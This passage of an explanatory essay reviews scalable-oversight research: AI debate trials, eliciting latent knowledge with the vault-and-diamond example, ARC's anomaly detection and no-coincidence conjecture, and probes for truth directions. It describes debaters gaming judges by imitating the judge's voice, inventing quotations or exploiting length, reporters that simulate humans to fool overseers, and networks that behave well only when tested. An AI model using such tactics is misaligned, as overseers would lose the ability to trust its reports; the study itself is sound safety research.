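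In 2024, a Google DeepMind team ran some of its debate tasks, including college-level mathematics and science, without hidden text. Later papers, including one from the same company, call the results mixed, and Carro and colleagues note that without hidden information debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered unaided. Quanta Magazine overstated the results when it reported that debate always improved accuracy.

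### People judging unfamiliar science

The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, whose AI juries came up earlier, also used no hidden text. In its human part, participants made 507 judgments about ten scientific and technical developments that few laypeople know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about the topic and another argued for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants chose between the statements before and after the debate.

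About half the participants started with a false general belief that made the false statement seem more plausible. For example, American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners, but someone who thinks such airliners never existed will probably also think the policy dealt only with exploratory research.

| What participants did between the two answers | Right before | Right after |
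|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, with a group discussion to follow | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, with a discussion with two AIs to follow | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the first gain is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it is less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. This group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have risen somewhat if people had just guessed again. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The debate group finished nine percentage points above the consultancy group, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap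 that large about one time in four.

The better evidence is that all four groups that read debates improved, but the consultancy group didn't. Discussion afterwards added almost nothing. Combining people's separate answers worked better. When the researchers sorted participants into groups and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

More confident participants were also right somewhat more often. Among participants who read a debate on their question, whether or not a discussion among people followed, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A developer could train only on these high-confidence verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

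### When an AI judge gains from a debate

AI judges benefited much less from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The first two models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they are poor substitutes for a judge who lacks the knowledge to answer alone.

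When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief, debate strengthened the model's existing leaning. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one.

The jury results also suggest that wrong answers can be persuasive. In panels of three judges built from one model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern. The outnumbered judges who were right had been slightly more confident than those who were wrong. But the difference in how often they switched was not significant once the researchers controlled for confidence, and it reversed in panels that mixed models. I would not put much weight on it as evidence that lies are generally easier to defend.

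Elasky and colleagues suggest why only some AI judges gain from a debate. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree with the answer and explained why. A weaker model that could see the whole task then judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also examined a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the answer for itself.

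| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
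| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion and treated it as evidence. All five debaters could solve more of the tasks than their judges, so being better at the tasks was not enough to make debate help. This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the team simplified the judge's instructions.

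The gains came mainly from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited, the fraction of wrong answers that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy. This fraction is f in the formula for the share of approved answers that are right. If an AI is right half the time and the judge approves every right answer, cutting f from 30% to 22% raises the share of approved answers that are right from about 77% to 82%.

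However, the experiment is weak evidence about whether truth beats lies, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and nobody had to lie. A single critique also worked as well as a full debate, and judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work that adds mathematics, also finds no benefit from rebuttals. The theory of debate depends on several rounds that narrow a dispute to one step, so these results are better evidence for flaw-checking than for debate.

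Two AIs may help a judge more by working together than by competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that judge accuracy improved by an average of 12.9% when the AIs checked together whether their arguments were valid instead of trying to persuade the judge.

### Training debaters to win

Irving and his co-authors proposed debate as a way to train AIs, but most experiments use models that haven't been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain of about four percentage points on questions about the QuALITY stories. An earlier attempt by another researcher had found no significant gain. The experimenters still assigned the debaters their sides.

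In the Google DeepMind experiment that Brown-Cohen and Kenton described in August 2026, the main debater, Alice, chose her own answer. She wrote a solution to a hard competition mathematics problem, and Bob wrote a short critique of it. A weaker model, which never changed, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob got the rest. One model played both roles and learned from both. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

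| What Alice's reward depended on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the first method and the last. The gain in peak accuracy was small. More importantly, debate kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which is valuable because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without Bob as critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept her claims without checking them.

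In early runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won on almost all problems because their length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Bob eventually became a nitpicking opponent even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions.

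In another part of the experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers, which tests more directly whether truth is easy to defend. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions himself, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. He could tell which solutions were right but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy. The task also made Bob's job unusually hard, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, which could be right even if one of her steps was faulty.

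Debate can still train Alice well when its verdicts are poor. Suppose Bob attacks every solution and wins against 90% of the wrong ones and 70% of the right ones. He misleads the judge about most of the right solutions, but Alice still wins three times as often with a right solution (30%) as with a wrong one (10%). This may explain a result that Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss from another team's experiment, in which the solutions became more accurate even while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Such a critic is a serious problem for an overseer who also wants to rely on the verdicts.

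When the judge was too weak to solve the problems, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. So rebuttals may matter in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found that they made no difference to the verdicts of untrained models.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that a weak judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. The trial therefore provides no evidence that a better critic helps truth win, though with only 28 questions it could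 easily have missed a modest benefit.

Evidence that better debaters lead to better verdicts therefore comes mostly from the experiments with hidden stories. Engels and colleagues found that, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, verdicts improved with the judge's general ability but hardly changed with the debaters' ability. This is at least mildly reassuring, since stronger debaters did not overwhelm the judge. But the result assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and in practice they might collude.

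### When models argue against what they believe

A model assigned the false answer in a debate isn't necessarily lying, because it may believe that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured what four models believed before having them debate. They used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

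All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. In debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, which suggests that it already favored one side. If models trained on similar data share views, a debater that defends its own view is often defending the judge's view too.

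Other results from the experiment count against the claim. When the researchers showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that contradicted that model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. When debaters could choose a side and the researchers described the judge as disagreeing with them, they also tended to abandon their own view. A debater trained to win has the same reason to do so. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models, an advantage unrelated to truth or belief.

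These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge got them right. It shows that sincerity can help a debater win, which is useful to an overseer only if the debater's beliefs are true.

### What the trials have not tested

Trials on questions with known answers can measure accuracy, but they leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The debates are short, and many experiments assign one side the correct answer, whereas debaters in training can choose whichever answer earns the most reward. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments on debate do not generalise to other oversight methods, and propose measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by deceiving. This measure is a more direct test of the assumption behind debate than a judge's accuracy, because training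 reinforces whatever earns reward.

The usual baseline can also make debate look better than it is. It uses a consultant who is wrong half the time, whereas a real AI system may be right most of the time, so an overseer can score well simply by believing it. *Confirmation bias* reports a preliminary experiment with 192 people in which a language model alone answered 75% of questions correctly. People who could consult it scored 69%, or 73% if they also saw its arguments for both answers. The arguments may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers, although doing so stops being safe once the model has a reason to mislead them.

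Michael and colleagues acknowledged in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that their judges began with no strong opinions, and that harder questions might lead to a stalemate in which both debaters' best arguments are too complex for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are the worst case of such a stalemate. Irving wrote in comments on his post with Brown-Cohen that the oversight experiments since Barnes's physics debates had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect the problem.

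Debate trials could easily miss obfuscated arguments that work only occasionally. If a liar could win with one on one question in 20, that would affect about five verdicts in a trial with 92 judgments. The margin of error on the judges' accuracy in such a trial is about ten percentage points, or nine verdicts. Most debaters in these trials also have little chance to discover the tactic, since they get a few hundred words and no training in how to use it. But a debater that trains on millions of questions could learn to recognize where the tactic works and use it there.

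In the same discussion, Barnes asked for experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many judgments, so each one has to be quick and shallow. She would prefer experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. By her standard, 58% for people reading about unfamiliar science and 76% for AI judges of hidden stories are failures, even though each beat its baseline. Irving agreed that a high standard had set the physics debates apart from some later work, and said his team hoped to run more trials with people and build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments.

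## What an AI knows can be translated into human terms

Debate can only draw on what an AI can argue for. An AI that translates a word as "grudging" because of slight patterns across thousands of sentences may be right but have no argument that a judge could follow. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to train a reporter that answers questions from what the AI has already worked out, without requiring the AI to argue for its answers. This is possible only if that knowledge can be translated into terms people use.

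### Two reporters with the same score

The vault's AI has a part that forecasts the camera's video, which Christiano and colleagues call the *predictor*. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video people like. Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows it still on its pedestal. The predicted video never shows the diamond missing, so people approve of it.

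The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, with access to what the predictor computes to predict the video. People train the reporter only on scenes they can label with confidence.

Christiano and colleagues treat both the predictor and the person as *Bayesian networks* to see what the reporter might learn. These consist of variables, arrows that show which variables depend on which, and probabilities for each dependence. Anyone who knows the values of a few variables can calculate how likely each value of the others is. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in the room, while a person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

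A *direct translator* searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports which of the person's values covers that location. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
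| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that shows it in place | No | Yes |

Training covers only scenes like the first two, so the reporters get the same score. If people mislabel even a few scenes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

### What a solution takes for granted

For ELK to work, there must be a fact about what the AI knows, and that knowledge must determine the answer to the person's question. If the predictor tracks atoms, the arrangement of atoms must determine whether the vault contains a diamond. Training must also be able to measure something that favours the direct translator.

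Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say what the translating functions are, "or even why we should expect them to exist". Their intuition is that the predictor and the person both predict well because their variables correspond to something real. A translator could then go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the person's variables.

Perfect training, as defined at the start, would select the direct translator whenever the two reporters tied, but real training needs a measurable difference between them. Whether that difference exists depends partly on how far the AI's concepts are from ours, so even this requirement depends on more than the learner.

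### Training on cases that fool people

One approach is to find correctly labeled scenes that would fool a human watcher. Someone could create them by operating the vault herself, trying to fool the people watching, and labeling the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits number 9. A watcher who thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this watcher gives the wrong answer. A reporter that imitates a more thorough watcher, who considers all hundred, answers correctly throughout training but fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

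AI assistants might teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that debate and amplification produce honest assistants that do science as well as they can. But training a network may still be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process that people can follow. A network that predicts how proteins fold could take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The vault's AI could then exploit something that the assistants didn't have enough compute to explain.

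People could instead search for whatever model of the world predicts the videos best and adopt it. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case its users would predict the camera's output very well but not know how to label the scenes. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*. The natural abstractions hypothesis implies that the mismatch won't be severe.

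They worry more about a model whose parts match no concept people would recognise than about one that thinks in atoms. They don't think the atomic case is the most likely mismatch, and a translation might be fairly easy to pick out there. They compare the overseer to someone who receives the code of the simulation she lives in. Once she found the true match between the code and everyday life, it might "click into place". But they want a procedure for recognising the match in any model, and they don't have one.

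### Five ways to favour the translator

Friedl and colleagues later proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, so better labels are unlikely to be enough. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty, based on how the reporter works internally, that would fall more heavily on the human simulator than on an honest reporter.

Preferring simplicity may favor the translator when the two ontologies are close, because a translator needs only a definition of each human concept, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator's size grows with the distance between the ontologies, and the simulator's depends only on people. Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Some patterns of live cells behave like objects, such as a five-cell "glider" that moves diagonally.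 In their example, people in that world see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects. The translator has to specify every cell of the pattern behind each object, while the simulator needs only rules for how objects behave, so the simulator is simpler if an object consists of enough cells.

A penalty on computing time would favour a translator that looks up what the predictor has already inferred over a simulator that has to reason from the video. That advantage disappears if human-style reasoning takes little computation on the training questions and the predictor is so large that even looking up an answer means consulting a huge number of variables. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves more hope than the previous ones, because a clever choice of difficult training questions might still make translation faster.

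One could instead penalize reporters that wait for late stages of the predictor's work. Suppose a thief takes the diamond, and much later the screen in front of the camera tears. A translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor works out whether the video will reveal the theft. But suppose the thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore answers faster than an honest one.

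Another idea is to penalise reporters that work equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a suspected fake translator of Chinese by playing a recording in Japanese, which a fake will go on "translating". However, a dishonest reporter can evade the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. If the predictor is a physics simulation in which every atom obeys the same short laws, that description may be very short.

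A subtler test checks whether the AI's answers are consistent across many scenes. Suppose the AI knows that a harmless-looking action leads to camera tampering 49% of the time and to a successful defence of the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the scenes. People don't see the connection between the action and the tampering and give each event a 1% chance, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of scenes and a successful defence in another 25%, but hardly ever both. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. An overseer could penalise this odd negative correlation, which the direct translator doesn't produce.

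A dishonest reporter could start with the simulator's answers and adjust them until the pattern disappears. This requires information about where human expectations are wrong, but a model slightly better than the human one might be enough, and it would use a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument here "very far from watertight".

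These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. Most work only if the predictor is enormous or very unlike a human mind. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### Whether a network knows anything

Some people would object to the more basic assumption that a network knows things at all. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical language model that generates the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, then labels it a superstition when someone asks whether it is true. The model's task is to continue text, and both statements may be likely continuations. There may therefore be no belief behind them for a reporter to disclose, even though a person who made the same statements would seem to have known the truth and said something else.

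Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge, but they give four signs that together make a clear case of it: the question concerns something definite in the world, the network can predict how people use the relevant words, some feature of its computation reliably varies with the fact in question, and the network predicts better because of that feature. In the vault example, the feature would vary with whether a screen is blocking the camera, and the network would predict the wrong picture without it. Probes look for this sort of feature, and an overseer can use it whether or not it deserves to be called a belief.

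A harder objection is that there may be no fact about which translation is correct. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything a speaker is disposed to say. An interpreter who can inspect a network's internals has more evidence than speech provides, but with a sufficiently complicated translation scheme, the interpreter can find almost any structure in them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that if the translation is more complex than the predictor itself, a reporter can easily invent the structure that people hope to find. A limit on complexity therefore helps make a translation believable, though the Game of Life example shows that the same limit can favour the simulator.

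The human question may also have no clear answer. Suppose the overseer believes that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI represents viruses. Ten guests at a party fall ill, and the overseer asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer "yes" if the outbreak had its usual cause and "no" if someone had poisoned the guests, but they wouldn't count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK. They restrict the problem to questions whose answer would be obvious to anyone who understood what had happened. They hope this is enough for safety, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

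Their example of a chair shows how much the restriction still includes. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair. But the reason it looks the same is clear, and "nothing has happened to it" is plainly a false explanation.

### The normal reason for a picture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report originated, later built its approach around such reasons. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed a test that doesn't require translating "diamond". Researchers collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. They then examine the predictor's internal workings to explain why it predicts a diamond in those scenes. When the predictor shows a diamond in a new scene, they check whether the same explanation applies.

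For a predictor that simulates physics, the normal explanation for the picture of the diamond might be that the camera receives light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because he made the fake match. The normal explanation no longer applies, so the system raises an alarm. It should do so even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because the original atoms did not stay put.

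ARC's method doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. ARC expects it to be in a formal language, possibly as long and unreadable as the network, with an algorithm to apply it. The method therefore replaces the assumption that AI knowledge translates into human concepts with the assumption that someone can find explanations for striking regularities in a network's behaviour.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

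The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimals of π instead of 10%, he would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

The conjecture is about *reversible circuits*, which are built from logic gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Each circuit C turns one string of 3n bits into another. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

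With n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits. Ten of them must be zero, which leaves 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs to consider. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect this to happen about 1,024 times. The chance that it never happens is

(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴

or about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property all the same. One that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and this takes a sentence to explain.

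Neyman conjectures that such reasons always exist and are easy to check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- if P(C) is true, V accepts C with some advice whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V does not accept C with any advice.

There are so many possible 30-bit circuits that some have the property by luck, but the conjecture is about what happens as n grows. The chance that a circuit has the property by luck shrinks far faster than the number of polynomial-size circuits grows, so large circuits should practically never have it by luck.

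If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP means that every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof. Neyman's version requires less than proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property.

It has to be this lenient because some circuits have the property only by luck. A circuit could leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases would then matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros, so the property would hold about 37% of the time. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property. The only structure that could be described in the advice is that the first n bits don't matter, which is equally true of circuits that lack the property.

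### For and against the conjecture

The case for the conjecture comes mostly from experience in mathematics. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. When Neyman wrote, mathematicians could explain why, although their proof relied on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given one plausible assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This result makes the conjecture more useful if true, but also gives sceptics more consequences to challenge.

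Some surprising facts are true by chance and need no further explanation. Hilton points out that ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each should occur 1% of the time, we should expect about ten to occur by chance. The principle covers only coincidences beyond the number expected by chance. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

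The larger problem for oversight is that a reason can exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concedes that if a network's weights hid its structure this well, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. If that takes as much compute as the training itself, the total compute doubles.

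### What ARC has published since

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more measurable goal. Its paper from that year, *Competing with sampling*, states the *matching sampling principle*. Under this principle, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network can estimate the network's average output by analysing its structure. The estimate is at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time.

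The gain could be enormous for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that from random runs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

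ARC's estimators are not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, the inference Hume questioned. Suppose an estimator starts with a structural argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it revises its estimate only for the 100 inputs it ran. To do better, it needs an explanation of why the network outputs 1. So if a deceptive network behaves well whenever someone tests it, the estimator would not count those tests as evidence that the network behaves well on other inputs.

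The published successes are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for simple layered networks with random weights, and shows in theory and in experiments that it is substantially more efficient than sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. For trained networks, ARC reported only partial progress in 2025, on two-layer networks in which training had adjusted just one layer.

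According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) 2026 account, work on detecting when a network gives a familiar answer for unfamiliar reasons is mostly "on the back burner", and nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC also reports that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into usable advice.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left very sceptical of the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that some of what a network does has no deeper explanation. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write. If we accept this as a brute fact, we might also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well when asked, and we could then miss deception.

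An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that explanations may now take only facts about the data as given, and must account for everything the network computes from that data. The claim that a network always behaves well is also about as complicated as the network itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it. This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but no one has yet tested it on a trained network of any complexity. False alarms are another worry. If a guard takes the diamond away for cleaning and puts it back, the diamond is safe but appears on camera for an unusual reason.

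### When the reporter agrees with the overseer

If nothing in training favours the direct translator, the overseer may get a human simulator and be unable to tell, because it answers correctly wherever she could check. When the thief puts up his screen, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because she would conclude that from the picture. Using its answers to choose between plans makes matters worse, since a plan that fools her will also get a favourable report.

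As a stopgap, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised is probably not simulating a human. This helps if at least one reporter is translating what the AI knows, but if all of them are simulating a human, they will all report what the overseer would have believed anyway.

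## Truth looks the same inside a model across topics and difficulty

If people can label only the scenes they understand, training may produce a human simulator that passes every test they can set. An overseer could get around this if networks represented "this is true" in the same way whatever the topic and however hard the question. She could find that signal using questions she can answer, then read it on ones she can't.

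The first part of the assumption is that some feature of the network's internal activity separates what the network represents as true from what it represents as false, both on questions people can check and on questions they can't. The second part is that labels for the checkable questions are enough to find that feature. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the feature might exist without anyone being able to find it.

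The assumption requires a model to represent truth the same way across topics and difficulty, so finding a truth signal on some topics doesn't establish it. A network could have one signal for geography and another for chemistry, and probes would find each wherever labels exist. Honest answers on hard questions don't establish the assumption either, because a model could answer honestly about both subjects while using separate signals, or have a single signal and give answers that don't match it.

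A network might learn a single signal for truth because it would help predict text. A careful author tends to be right about geography as well as history, so a network that tracks accuracy can reuse the same signal on every subject. This depends on how accuracy is distributed across human writing, which is a fact about the world. But tracking what most authors believe also helps predict text, and most authors are right on most subjects, so a signal for common belief would usually match a signal for truth.

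### How a probe learns what to look for

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical supervised probe. They give a language model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record its internal activity at the final full stop. The model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer of the model they mainly study, Llama-3.1-8B, the activity is a list of 4,096 numbers. They subtract the average list, call the result h, and fit a weight for each number, so that the probe's probability that the statement is true is

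p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

The probe computes the score w·h by multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. Researchers call the list of weights, w, a *truth direction*. For simple facts about cities, the probe learns its weights from 1,116 labelled statements and is tested on 478 others.

A good result on such a test does not show that the weights pick out truth. Suppose a network has one internal number for whether a statement is true (1 or −1) and a stronger one for whether most people would agree with it (2 or −2). If truth and popular opinion always match in the training statements, ordinary training that starts from zero gives the second number twice the weight of the first, so the score is proportional to the first number plus twice the second.

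| Statement | True? | Do most people agree? | Internal numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training:* Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | 1, 2 | 5 |
| *Training:* Paris is in Japan | No | No | −1, −2 | −5 |
| *Test:* Bats are blind | No | Yes | −1, 2 | 3 |
| *Test:* Bananas are berries | Yes | No | 1, −2 | −3 |

This probe would classify every further statement about famous cities correctly and get every popular misconception wrong. To expose the error, an overseer would need to label misconceptions rather than more statements about cities, but she can't correctly label the misconceptions she shares.

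Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

### New topics and the word "not"

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that large enough language models represent truth linearly, which means that a weighted sum of a model's activations can separate true statements from false ones. The weighted sums they found also worked on new topics and sentence structures. *Rift* (2026) reports that, in a small model, a probe trained on honest and false answers about geography made no mistakes on science or history. But the experiment used only 12 facts per subject, and the probe may have picked up on the form of the answers rather than their truth.

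In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some earlier probes stopped working on negated statements. Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2024. In their account, one direction in the network tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains "not", and another reverses when it does. Both directions separate true from false in statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those statements may rely on the one that reverses.

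Poulis and colleagues repeated the test at every layer. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe for city statements is almost perfect on plain statements, but its AUROC on negated ones is close to 0. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would do this, since "Paris is not in France" pairs them correctly and is false. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way handles negation well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explains about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable direction explains about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had studied, each explains about a third, and in later layers the stable direction explains more.

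This supports the assumption, at least for simple facts, because the general signal was present and earlier probes were applied to layers too early in the model to detect it. But the researchers needed labels for the negated statements to tell which layers to trust.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder without changing the subject, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was there but the first probe failed to detect it. In arithmetic, a probe that worked well for one operation, as in 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse with two and worse still with three.

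Truth directions also depend on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt asks whether a statement is correct before presenting it, the directions for simple facts become almost perpendicular to those found without the question. But the question can also help a probe work across topics. At one late layer, adding it raised the average score of a probe for one-step arithmetic on simple facts about cities from 0.96 to 1.0.

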